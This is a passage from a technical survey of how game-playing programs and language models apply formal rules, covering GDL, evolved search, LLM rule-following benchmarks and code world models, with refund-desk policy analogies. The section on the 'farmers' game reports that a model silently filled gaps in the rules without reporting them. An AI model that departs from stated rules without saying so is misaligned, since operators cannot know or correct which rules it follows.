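Only `X1` and `Y1` appear on both sides of the rule, so the rest of the move must concern the other board. Replacing these terms with plain names, as in `next(f) <= does(oplayer, m)`, removes this clue without changing the game.

Hufschmitt's 2016 program avoids this by grounding the rules and building a logic circuit from them. It then guesses the effects of moves using rules of thumb that suit existing games. It split 32 of 40 games successfully in under five seconds each, but it still hadn't finished Hex or one other game after an hour.

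The program analyzed Chomp incorrectly. In this game, players eat pieces of a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned square loses. Most moves only remove squares, and the rules express removal by leaving facts out, so the program classified these moves as having no effect. A player that relied on this result would treat them all as equal and could not avoid the poison. The fault was at least easy to spot, because the graph contained an unusually large number of isolated facts and moves.

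The 2019 program has a better safeguard because it simulates the whole game under the complete rules and uses the split only to choose among moves. The complete rules supply the legal moves, the next state and the ending, so a bad split can waste the search but cannot make an illegal move look legal. The program also raises an alarm if the same move in the same part ever leads to two different results, since this means something outside that part has affected it.

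An operator could use the same arrangement when testing a policy. If each of a shop's 1,000 orders is either refunded or not, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, but only 2,000 cases if each order can be checked separately. A rule that allows each customer three refunds a month would connect that customer's orders. A gate that checked each refund separately would approve them all and exceed the limit, so the gate should apply the full rules even if the tests check orders separately.

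### Players that learn

FluxPlayer's fuzzy scores give every condition the same weight and do not improve with experience. Haufe and colleagues describe an attempt to change this by translating the `goal` rules into a neural network. The network starts with a sensible evaluation because its connections come from the rules, and it then adjusts its weights using match results. In 2010 they still considered the evidence for this approach thin.

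Ten years later, Goldwaser and Thielscher's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* extended AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to games written in GDL. The results were competitive with earlier general players. Such a network learns one game at a time, so the player has to train again whenever it receives new rules. The network learns to guess at good play, as a heuristic does, and the player still gets the legal moves from the rules.

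### Search programs written by language models

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used language models to write the player's code. It divided the player into two parts. The search procedure is the same for every game and determines which moves to explore, how to update their values and which move to play. The other part contains knowledge about a single game: which moves look promising, how good a position is and, where players cannot see everything, what the hidden facts might be.

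A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed changes to the C++ code of both parts, an automated system tested the new versions, and the better ones became the starting point for further changes. The fifty training games included board games, poker variants and cooperative games.

The difficulty was to tell which part deserved the credit for a win, since a mediocre search can look good with an accurate evaluation. Li and colleagues therefore compared each new search with a standard one that used the same game knowledge. The standard was PUCT, the version of MCTS in AlphaZero, which gives more attention to moves that look promising in advance. The measure of improvement was:

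(new score − PUCT's score) / (best possible score − PUCT's score)

If the best possible score is 1, and PUCT averages 0.2 while the new search averages 0.6, the result is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which means the new search achieved half of the possible improvement over PUCT. This puts games with very different scores on one scale.

#### Results against 15 other search methods

Five independent runs each produced a search procedure. Li and colleagues compared these with 15 established kinds of MCTS, which they had tuned on the training games, at 50 milliseconds per move. All the methods used the same game knowledge. The table shows the share of games in which the evolved search ranked above another method, averaged over the five runs:

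| Test games | Number | Above PUCT | Above plain UCT | Above its closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 50 | 65.2% | 61.5% | 58.7% |
| Unseen games designed by people | 19 | 62.2% | 59.7% | 52.4% |
| Games generated by computer | 360 | 70.4% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 52.9% | 54.2% | 52.9% |

The 360 generated games are the best evidence that the search works on new rules, because they were not used in the evolution and do not appear in any textbook. The evolved search has a consistent but moderate advantage, though plain UCT, the method CadiaPlayer used in 2007, still ranked higher in roughly two of five games. In the last row, where neural networks supplied the game knowledge, the evolved search did no better than PUCT within the margin of error.

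The five runs arrived at different formulas. The most consistent one increases exploration by a factor of 1 + 0.05 ln *n* when there are *n* legal moves, or 1.17 for 30 moves. It adds another 25% when players have hidden information. When Li and colleagues removed its components one at a time, every removal hurt play with neural networks, but the effects on the other games were mixed, so it is unclear why the combination works.

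#### Where the evolved players failed

Li and colleagues used three small games of hidden information, two of poker and one of dice, to measure how much a perfect opponent could win against each player. The evolved search reduced this loss, and in one poker game it did better with 50 simulations than PUCT did with 1,000. But adding the evolved code for guessing the hidden facts raised the loss from 0.91 to 1.21 in the other poker game and from 0.47 to 0.57 in the dice game. That code inferred an opponent's cards from the opponent's behaviour, so an opponent who bluffed could lead it to a confident but wrong guess.

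Specialised programs remained far stronger than the evolved players. At medium and high settings, the specialised programs won nearly every game. Even against the weakest settings, the evolved players scored 32–41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that a better search makes good use of the available knowledge about a game but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

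The system also needs a lot of computation before play begins, so it could not have evolved a new search during a competition's start clock. For each of the 19 unseen games, it had a language model write several candidate heuristics from the rules and chose one through a tournament among them, without repeating the evolution. The simulator always supplied the legal moves, so a poor heuristic could lead to a loss but not an illegal move.

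## Tests of language models that apply rules directly

A general game player gets its legal moves from an engine, but a language agent with only its operator's rules in the prompt must work out for itself what they permit. Several groups have tested how well language models do this, mostly with games, because a program can then check every answer.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, ran the test that comes closest to general game playing. They gave the original GDL rules of 35 games to four models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then compared each answer with the output of an exact simulator. The models had four tasks:

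1. Write the next state, given a state and one move for each player.
2. List every legal move for every player in a given state.
3. Work out the initial state from the rules, apply five joint moves supplied in the prompt, and write the final state.
4. Do the same with five joint moves of their own choice, which had to be legal but not good.

Each game had 20 test cases per task, for a total of 700 cases per task. The table gives the share of answers that were right in every detail. A correct GDL engine would score 100% on every task.

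| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five moves of its own, and the state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

The prompts instructed the models to give only the answer. This probably hurt Llama 3.3 most, because it is the only one of the four models that can't reason at length before answering.

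The averages also depend on the choice of games. Świechowski and colleagues started with 86 descriptions. They kept the games with the largest states, those whose states changed most from move to move, those on which the models did best or worst in a trial run, and those on which the models differed most. The resulting set includes five versions of checkers and three of Othello, so 95.6% is not an estimate for GDL games in general.

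### Applying one move and listing them all

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the next chess position correctly in 85% of cases but listed all the legal moves correctly in only 15%. Applying a knight move from g1 to f3 requires a model to empty one square, fill another, pass the turn to Black and copy the rest of the board. The move in the prompt supplies the values of most variables in the rules. A model listing the legal moves has to find those values itself. It must follow each piece in each direction until something is in the way, discard any move that leaves the player's own king in check, and work out when the list is complete, which the prompt doesn't show.

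The model is also more likely to make a mistake when the list of legal moves is long. If it handles each of 30 moves correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only about 55% of the time (0.98<sup>30</sup>).

Świechowski and colleagues suggest a different reason, that a state forms one coherent concept whereas each legal move is a separate one. But the amount of searching each game requires fits the individual results better. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the moves perfectly in all 20 positions for each of 23 games, and 91 of its 113 failures came from just six games, including the three versions of Othello. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the model has to look in up to eight directions from every empty square. In Rubik's cube, by contrast, the same twists are always available. Even Llama 3.3 listed them perfectly,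 but it got the resulting cube right in only 15% of cases.

An agent at the refund desk usually needs to find only one permitted tool call. But it needs the complete list before telling a customer it can do nothing for her, because it is in effect claiming that no useful call is permitted. A model that overlooks legal moves will sometimes be wrong about this.

### Wrong answers with high scores

Besides counting perfect answers, Świechowski and colleagues measured how far each answer overlapped with the correct one, using the Jaccard index:

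J = |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|

Y is the correct set of facts or moves, and Y′ is the model's set. The index divides the number of items the two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If a position has 30 legal moves and the model leaves one out, it scores 29/30, or 0.97, even though its list is incorrect.

Overlap scores overstate accuracy even more for states, since most facts don't change from one state to the next. If a chess state consists of the contents of 64 squares and whose turn it is, an ordinary move changes three of these 65 facts. The old and new positions then contain 68 distinct facts between them and share 62, so a program that ignored the move and returned the old position would score 0.91. Llama 3.3 averaged 0.973 on the next chess position, yet only 15% of its answers were fully correct.

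For operator rules, the share of perfect answers is the safer measure. A model might track a dozen facts about a conversation and get only one wrong, but if that fact is which payment method the customer confirmed, the refund goes to the wrong place. The measure does, however, treat all errors alike.

### Five moves ahead

Errors build up over longer sequences, but fairly slowly. When the prompt supplied the moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered perfectly 86.3% of the time after one move, 80.0% after three, 73.4% after five and 70.3% after ten. The loss between the first move and the tenth was about 2% per move.

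The loss in accuracy was larger when the model had to derive the initial state from the rules and then apply a single move. It was right in 86.3% of these cases, compared with 95.6% when the prompt contained the current state. Two small versions of checkers account for more than half of the difference. Their rules describe both white and black squares at the start but carry only the black ones forward, so the white squares should disappear after one move. Models often kept them, which is the reverse of a mistake people make when writing GDL, forgetting to carry facts forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 40 of these one-move cases, with an overlap of about 0.5, roughly the score for an answer that keeps all the white squares.

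Some failures were errors of syntax rather than reasoning. In the game Battle Brushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% after one move, 5% after two, 30% after five and 90% after ten. Its overlap score equaled its share of perfect answers each time, so every imperfect answer must have scored zero. The checking program gave zero to any answer it could not read, and Świechowski and colleagues note that the model repeatedly wrote invalid syntax in this game while getting the facts right. A shop's software would normally reject a malformed tool call, so this kind of error is less dangerous than a well-formed call that breaks the policy.

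When the models chose their own moves, an illegal move reduced the score for that case to zero. In Battle Brushes, the models sometimes moved diagonally, although the rules allow only four directions. The `legal` rule there depends on a condition, `adjacent`, defined elsewhere in the text. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of perfect answers fell from 65% with given moves to 10% with its own, but its average overlap was still 0.915. Most of these failures were therefore small errors in the final position, not illegal moves.

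Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse in games whose `next` rules depend on long chains of other rules (a correlation of −0.53), and Gemini 2.5 Flash in games with many such rules (−0.60). These figures are only suggestive, because Świechowski and colleagues compared 40 properties across 35 games, several of them near-copies. Their data also list one version of Bomberman as having no `next` rules, which must be a mistake.

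### New names for the same rules

A GDL engine gives the same answers whatever the symbols are called, as with the Dutch version of tic-tac-toe. A language model might instead rely on what it knows about words such as `cell` and `capture`. To find out, Świechowski and colleagues repeated the task with five given moves after replacing every name except the GDL keywords. The table again shows the share of perfect answers:

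| New names | `cell` becomes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original rules) | `cell` | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | `AoinIj6` | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | `term12` | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated words | `openvessel` | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where the 9-point drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The word is too weak for GPT-OSS, which lost four fifths of its perfect answers with random strings and almost all of them with unrelated words. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loss from placeholders also grew with the number of moves, from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten.

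Ordinary words hurt the three stronger models' performance more than random strings did, and the difference was significant for each model. This is probably because a familiar word's usual meaning interferes with the rules. Numbered placeholders have no such meaning, but similar ones, such as `term12` and `term13`, are easy to confuse.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 40% of the total gap between the two conditions comes from the three versions of a single game, Othello. The model got 70%, 65% and 45% of cases right in these versions with random strings, but only 0%, 5% and 5% with unrelated words.

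The new words were neutral ones from a list about nature, tools and furniture, and weren't chosen to contradict the rules. An operator's policy can be more misleading. If a shop uses "refund" to mean store credit, an agent that follows the word's usual meaning would return the customer's money, which the policy forbids. The renaming results suggest that the shop should use a term such as "store credit" instead of redefining a familiar one.

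### Rules that the models added

In the game `farmers`, players buy and grow goods. Its author apparently forgot two rules, so when a player buys or grows one kind of good, nothing carries the player's other goods into the next state. For example, a farmer with wheat who buys cotton ends up with the cotton but no wheat.

The game is still playable without the missing rules, and in GDL the text means that the wheat is lost, but the models acted as if those rules were there. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omissions. During the simulation, it repaired them without comment, but the prompt had told it to return only the state. Most tool calls also lack a field for reporting doubts about the policy.

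The same thing could happen at the refund desk. In the GDL listing, a customer's "yes" lasts for only one move. If Ana agrees to a refund on her gift card and the agent looks her up again before issuing the refund, her "yes" has lapsed and the refund is illegal. A model may well assume that her "yes" still counts, as most people would.

Even if the model's version is what the operator intended, the operator cannot tell which rules the agent is following. Staff who test the agent see sensible behaviour and never learn that the text has a gap, and another model, or the same one on another day, may fill the gap differently. A gate that follows the text exactly would block a call that the agent considers permitted. One game cannot show how often models do this, but it does suggest an easy precaution. Before the agent goes into service, an operator can ask a model to look for omissions in the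 policy, and can then correct the text.

### Illegal moves in chess

Chess tests language models on familiar rules, which appear many times in their training data. In August 2025, Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data scientists, opened its Game Arena with a chess knockout between eight language models. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (PedroPinhata, 2025) covers the first four matches. A model had four attempts to produce a legal move and lost the game if all four failed.

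Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 by making illegal moves. None of the games lasted more than eight moves. It played well while it could follow known openings. After that, it sometimes got the positions of the pieces wrong, and at other times had them right but moved a piece illegally. Only one of the four matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro against Claude 4 Opus, had more checkmates than forfeits. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) attribute 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the competition to illegal moves. To prevent such moves, they had the model write a program that checks its moves.

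The 78% is a share of lost games, which can be very different from a share of moves. *Game Arena* (2026) describes the procedure for ranking models, in which each pair plays 40 games. The prompt contains the current position and every move so far. After an illegal move, the model is told only that the move was invalid and has to try again. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are illegal, independently of one another. It would fail four times in a row, ending the game, on only 0.8% of its turns (0.3<sup>4</sup>), so it would finish 72% of games in which it had to make 40 moves. A model can therefore complete most of its games while often attempting illegal moves. In a shop without a gate to block illegal actions, the first such attempt could already have moved money.

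### Rules in plain English

Several other tests state their rules in prose, as operators do. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) put the rules of the board game Ludo in the prompt and counted illegal moves in set positions. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made illegal moves in fewer than 1% of cases, Qwen-Plus in 4%, Llama 4 Scout in 8% and Gemma 3 12B in 10%. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made them in about 40%.

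Qwen-Plus made illegal moves only 4% of the time on average, but it broke one rule in Ludo far more often. A piece must reach the last square with an exact roll, so a player may not move it if the roll is too high. Qwen-Plus broke this rule 43% of the time in positions where it mattered. By contrast, even Qwen 2.5 7B made no illegal moves in positions where it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving an old one. An operator who tests an agent on typical conversations could get a similarly reassuring average, because exceptions in a policy rarely come up, so each exception needs its own test cases.

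Ludo is an old game that the models may have known from training. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, avoided this problem by having OpenAI's o1 invent new games, write the rules in English and program each game in Python. In one of them, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a square already claimed, and a player who leaves the opponent without a move wins. Their benchmark, gg-bench, consists of the 126 games, out of 1,000, that passed filters for bugs, endless play and unbeatable opponents.

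Each model played 30 matches of every game against a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 won between 7% and 10% of their matches. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won between 31% and 36%. Stronger versions of the programs beat the same opponents 91% of the time, so the games were winnable.

These results mainly measure strategy, because the prompt listed the valid moves at every turn and a model that chose something else got another try. Illegal moves account for only a small share of GPT-4o's failures, and most of the rest were ordinary defeats. In one lost game, o1 traded pieces while leaving its home side of the track undefended. gg-bench shows that models can read a new rulebook and still play badly, but it provides little evidence of whether they could have worked out the legal moves without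 the list.

The games also depend on o1 having correctly programmed the rules it wrote. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games by hand and found that all matched their descriptions, apart from details such as a fixed list of prime numbers. That result is still compatible with errors in up to a quarter of the games, because the sample was small.

### Newer models

All four models in the GDL study date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. Świechowski and colleagues have published their games, test cases and simulator, so anyone can repeat the test with a newer model.

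A test with arcade games gives some idea of the progress since then. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, translated formal rules for such games into English and showed the models each scene as a grid of characters. The model saw the rules and the current scene at every step, but not its own earlier moves. A later revision added Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often it won, alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro and a search program that had won a competition for this kind of game:

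| Game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 16% | 80% | 100% |
| Escape | 36% | 96% | 68% |
| Zelda | 8% | 76% | 76% |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 28% | 68% | 24% |
| Sokoban, levels by people | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Boulder Dash | 0% | 0% | 56% |

Each percentage for a language model comes from only 25 runs, but the improvement in the first four games is far too large to be due to chance. The improvement did not extend to Boulder Dash or to the harder Sokoban levels, where one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

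Illegal moves hardly matter in these games because walking into a wall has no effect. The more relevant errors are mistakes about how the rules change an object. When the player's character picks up a key, the character's symbol changes from `nokey` to `withkey`. The prompt contained both the rule and the new symbol, yet an earlier Gemini Pro model often responded as if the character had vanished. OpenAI's o3-mini handled the same change correctly. An agent faces a similar problem when an order's status changes halfway through a conversation.

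Giving the models a record of earlier steps did not reliably help. With the record, Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate in Aliens rose from 16% to 64%, while o3-mini's win rate in generated Sokoban fell from 52% to 16%. None of the differences remained significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

Language models have also improved at chess. In February, Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on Kaggle's leaderboard, well above the Gemini 2.5 models. However, ratings depend on both legal play and skill, so they can't be used to tell how much of the gain came from better rule-following. A model that had been losing most of its games through illegal moves would rise on the leaderboard if it only stopped making them.

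Models newer than those in the GDL study can still accept a state that the rules make impossible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes a chess position with a white pawn on the first rank, where no white pawn can ever stand. The prompt asked for a numerical evaluation, and the answer format had a field for errors. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast returned a number, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and named the misplaced pawn. This is only one position, and the chess engine Stockfish also gave it a score. Still, a refund agent may face a similar contradiction. If a record shows a refund on an unpaid order, the agent should report the contradiction before doing anything else.

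## Experiments with game rules that models turn into code

A language model that applies rules directly can make a new mistake on every turn. If it translates the rules into code instead, it has to get them right only once, and the code gives the same answer every time. This program, called an executable rule model, computes the legal actions and sometimes the next state.

Two Google DeepMind teams have had models turn game rules into code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a model write the whole game as a Python program. Five months later, in March 2026, Lou and colleagues asked a model for only two functions, one that checks whether a move is legal and one that suggests a move.

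### Writing the whole game

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code for Lehrach and colleagues. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Play five games with random moves and record every step: the state, the legal moves, the scores and what each player could see.
2. Give the model the rules in English together with the recordings. It writes functions for the legal moves, the next state, the scores, whose turn it is and what each player sees.
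3. Turn every recorded step into automatic tests and run the code against them.
4. If a test fails, show the model the code, the test and the error message, and have it write a new version. Repeat until every test passes or the model has had 500 calls.
5. Play with MCTS, using the finished code to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

A simplified test for tic-tac-toe, after X has taken the centre, looks like this:

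```python
state = {"board": [None]*4 + ["x"] + [None]*4,
         "current_player_mark": "o"}

assert "o(0,2)" in get_legal_actions(state)
assert "o(1,1)" not in get_legal_actions(state)

after = apply_action(state, "o(0,2)")
assert after["board"][2] == "o"
assert get_current_player(after) == 0      # X is player 0
```

The system keeps several versions of the program and chooses which one to repair next partly at random, favouring versions that pass many tests or have had few repairs. It can therefore return to an older version when a series of repairs doesn't help.

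Card games need one more function, because MCTS cannot simulate a game unless the hidden cards are filled in. The model writes code that takes everything a player has seen and done and produces one complete history, including the deal, that is consistent with it. To test this code, the system replays the history through the rule code and checks that the player would have seen the same things. In the main experiments, the recordings showed all the hidden cards, though the players never saw them during matches.

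### Results on ten games

Four of the ten games were new, so the model could not have seen code for them. They were tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board with four in a row to win, chess on a five-by-five board with unfamiliar pieces, a chase game called Quadranto, and a card game called Hand of War. Lehrach and colleagues measured accuracy on 10,000 steps from 100 fresh games, in which some players moved at random and others used MCTS with the true rules. The last column shows the results of 100 matches in which the code-based player went first against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

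| Game | Test accuracy | Model calls | Result against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2 | 5 wins, 95 draws |
| Connect Four | 100% | 2 | 100 wins, 2 by forfeit |
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 17 | 100 wins, all by forfeit |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 2 | 89 wins, 10 losses |
| Small chess (new) | 100% | 5 | 100 wins, 92 by forfeit |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 6 | 91 wins, 8 losses |
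| Hand of War (new) | 98.1% | 144 | 35 wins, 56 losses |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 4 | Average payoff −0.03 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 23 | Average payoff 8.90, against 3.31 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 500 | Average payoff 120.5, nearly all by forfeit |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their player beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games, all but Hand of War. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the code, so the comparison is between the model as a programmer and the same model as a player. As a player, it had the same rules and recordings but was not told which moves were legal, and one illegal move lost the match.

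That penalty decided several of the games. Over both seating orders, Gemini forfeited all 200 matches of backgammon and 189 of 200 in small chess, so the wins against it in those games are weak evidence about planning. In the larger tic-tac-toe, it never forfeited and still lost 182 of 200 matches, which is better evidence that code plus search plays well.

High accuracy on the test steps did not guarantee good play. In Hand of War, the code-based player lost more matches than it won, even against an opponent that moved at random. A second version guessed the hidden cards differently and clearly beat the random opponent, although its rule code was no more accurate, so the first version's guessing probably caused its losses. In backgammon, the code-based player lost 185 of 200 matches against MCTS with the true rules. This contradicts the paper's statement that neither player clearly won in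 any of the five games without hidden information. Backgammon is also the only one of those five games where the code made any errors in testing, about one in 1,500 steps, but it is unclear whether they caused the losses.

### Gin rummy

The paper gives two sets of figures for gin rummy. Its results table has 78% on the recorded games and 75% on the fresh ones, while its text has 84% and 79%. This report uses the table's figures. In both sets, the code failed many tests on the recorded games it was supposed to reproduce, even after the model had used all 500 calls.

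In gin rummy, players try to arrange their cards into sets and runs. A player whose leftover cards are worth ten points or less may "knock" to end the round. They must then declare their sets and runs one by one, the opponent may add cards to them, and the scoring depends on whose leftover cards are worth fewer points. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that this multi-stage ending was too hard to capture from a few recordings.

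The win over Gemini in this game is nearly meaningless because Gemini forfeited 99% of the matches when it went second and all of them when it went first. The code-based player forfeited 94% of its matches against MCTS with the true rules. All the average payoffs exactly match what would result if a player lost 123 points for forfeiting and the remaining matches cancelled out, so they show only which player broke the rules first.

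Against a random opponent, the code-based player forfeited only 4% or 13% of matches, depending on who started. Random players seldom collect a hand good enough to knock, so these games probably ended before the difficult part. The recordings also came from random play, so the model may have seen few examples of the rules that were hardest for it.

### Writing only the check

Lou and colleagues considered a complete rule model unnecessarily laborious for complex games. Their system, AutoHarness, has Gemini 2.5 Flash write two functions that read the game board as text:

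```python
def propose_action(board): ...           # suggest a legal move
def is_legal_action(board, action): ...  # True or False
```

The system runs the code in ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move. It passes up to five failures, with their error messages, back to the model for a rewrite. The model revises both functions if the check approved a move that the game then rejected, but only `propose_action` if the check had also rejected the move. As in the earlier project, the system keeps many versions of the code and chooses among them. It finishes when every move is legal or time runs out.

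Code of this kind can take over more or less of the player's work:

| Form | What the code does during play | What the model does during play |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Suggests a set of legal moves | Ranks them |
| Verifier | Checks the model's move and asks for another if it is illegal | Chooses a move |
| Full policy | Chooses the move | Nothing |

The verifier is the closest to a gate, since fixed code accepts or rejects each move that a model proposes. A filter would restrict an agent to the calls that the code suggests, so the agent would be unable to help customers who needed a call that the code omitted.

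#### No illegal moves in test runs

Lou and colleagues trained the code on 145 text games and removed any lists of available moves from the prompts. They then ran each game with ten new random seeds for 1,000 steps, and every move was legal. Many of the 145 games are near-copies of one another, such as 13 versions of the dice game Pig and nine of the number puzzle 2048. For the 32 games they used for matches, training took 14.5 rounds on average. Chess took the most, with 64, followed by Othello with 62.

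The two-player matches covered 16 games, each played 40 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 38.2%, and had the better record in nine of the games. It won 64.8% of its matches against plain Flash. In 16 one-player games, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.745 for Flash with the verifier, 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for plain Flash.

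The paper's summary says that the code prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games, but its own match results show otherwise. In seven of the 16 one-player games, some of the moves by Flash with the verifier were illegal:

| Game | Flash alone | Flash with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Peg jump | 68.0% legal | 98.3% legal |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% |
| Fifteen puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% |
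| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% |
| Lights Out | 100% | 99.8% |

A likely reason is that the code chose the moves in the test runs, while the language model chose them in the matches and tried moves that the code would never have generated. A gate has the same problem, so its tests have to include the calls that an agent might attempt, not just those that a careful programmer would make.

The test runs also don't measure whether the check is too strict. The procedure, as Lou and colleagues describe it, corrects the code after an illegal move but never after the check rejects a legal one. A check that approved only one legal move in each position would score 100%. The recordings in the other project list all the legal moves at each step, so tests based on them can catch a rule model that rejects legal moves. In code for a refund policy, the same error would deny customers refunds that the policy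 allows.

#### Code that plays by itself

For the full policy, Lou and colleagues changed the training score to 0 after an illegal move and to 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise, where *r* is the game's own reward between 0 and 1. A program that made an illegal move therefore always scored lower than one that followed the rules, even if the rule-following program lost the game. Training took about 89 rounds on average.

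The resulting programs made no illegal moves in the 16 one-player games and had an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. The larger model did better in five games and worse in three, but the programs had big leads in the fifteen puzzle and peg jump. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Lou and colleagues did not try this approach in two-player games, where a program would usually have to search ahead, which requires a model of the whole game.

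### Where the true rules came from

Both projects had a correct program for each game. One used it to make the recordings, and the other used it to report illegal moves. This information sometimes did more than correct small mistakes.

The rules Gemini received for the bargaining game were general advice on haggling, such as being patient and knowing when to walk away. They omit that the players divide three kinds of item and that a game has at most ten offers. Gemini's program contains both facts and passed 98% of the tests, so Gemini must have got them from recorded games or from memory of the game's public code. In the rules for Leduc poker, one line lets a player answer a raise with another raise in the second round of betting, but a later line, read literally, allows only a call or a fold. Recorded games can settle which is correct.

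A shop has no equivalent source for what its policy permits. Its software may carry out a forbidden refund without an error, so a system trained like AutoHarness would learn what the software accepts instead of what the policy permits. Records of past conversations are not much more reliable, because they include the staff's mistakes. Someone who knows the policy would have to label the records first.

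#### Rules that seldom matter

Even correct recordings test only the situations they contain. Here is a check for the refund desk that leaves out one of the policy's rules:

```python
def refund_is_legal(order, method):
    return (customer_of[order] in authenticated
            and (order, method) in confirmed)
```

The check doesn't compare the refund method with the original payment method, so it would let Ana, who paid by gift card, take her refund on a credit card. But the code would still pass every test if all the customers in the recordings asked for refunds the way they had paid. If one customer in 200 asks for a different method, a set of 100 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such case (0.995<sup>100</sup>). More testing helps, but even with the 10,000 test steps per game that AutoHarness ran, a rule that matters once in 100,000 steps would have a 90% chance of never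 coming up.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the earlier success on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that accuracy on random recordings does not guarantee that the code is good enough to play with. Its experiments include rules that seldom apply and the small chess variant, whose piece movements the model could not have recalled.

Search can make such errors more harmful. If the code wrongly shows a winning capture, MCTS will steer towards it, even if random players rarely reach it. Customers can likewise make errors in a shop's check more harmful, because those who want something the policy forbids may keep trying until a request gets through.

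One safeguard is to keep checking the code against what happens during play. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a tool that predicts the result of an action, carries it out, and cancels the rest of the plan if the prediction was wrong. This is useful in a puzzle. In a shop, it would detect the first wrong refund only after the money had been sent, and it might not detect the mistake at all, because the money would go to the credit card as the faulty code predicted.

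### Translation from the text alone

In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) tested how well models translate rules into code without feedback. They gave three models the rules of 12 board games, half of them obscure, and replaced the names of games and pieces (tic-tac-toe became "Peridot") so that the models could not simply recall existing code. Each model wrote every game in three ways: freely, for a fixed programming interface, and by adapting its free version to that interface. For each model and method, the table shows how many of the 12 programs had no errors.

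| Model | Written freely | Fixed interface | Adapted | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 5 | 6 | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 3 | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 27.8% |

Two of Claude's programs had programming errors, but all of its programs were playable. At least a third of each other model's programs were unplayable. Two of the models did much worse with the fixed interface than without it. An operator could not avoid this difficulty, because a gate has to fit the shop's existing software.

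The most common fault, found in 34 of the 108 programs, was rejecting valid moves or accepting invalid ones. Most versions of checkers ignored the rule that a player must capture when possible, even though the prompt stated it. In games with a placement phase, some programs ended play after the first move because the opponent had no pieces on the board yet. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions may have been unclear. They looked for errors by playing one or more ordinary rounds by hand, so a few programs they counted as perfect may fail in unusual positions.

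#### Game languages

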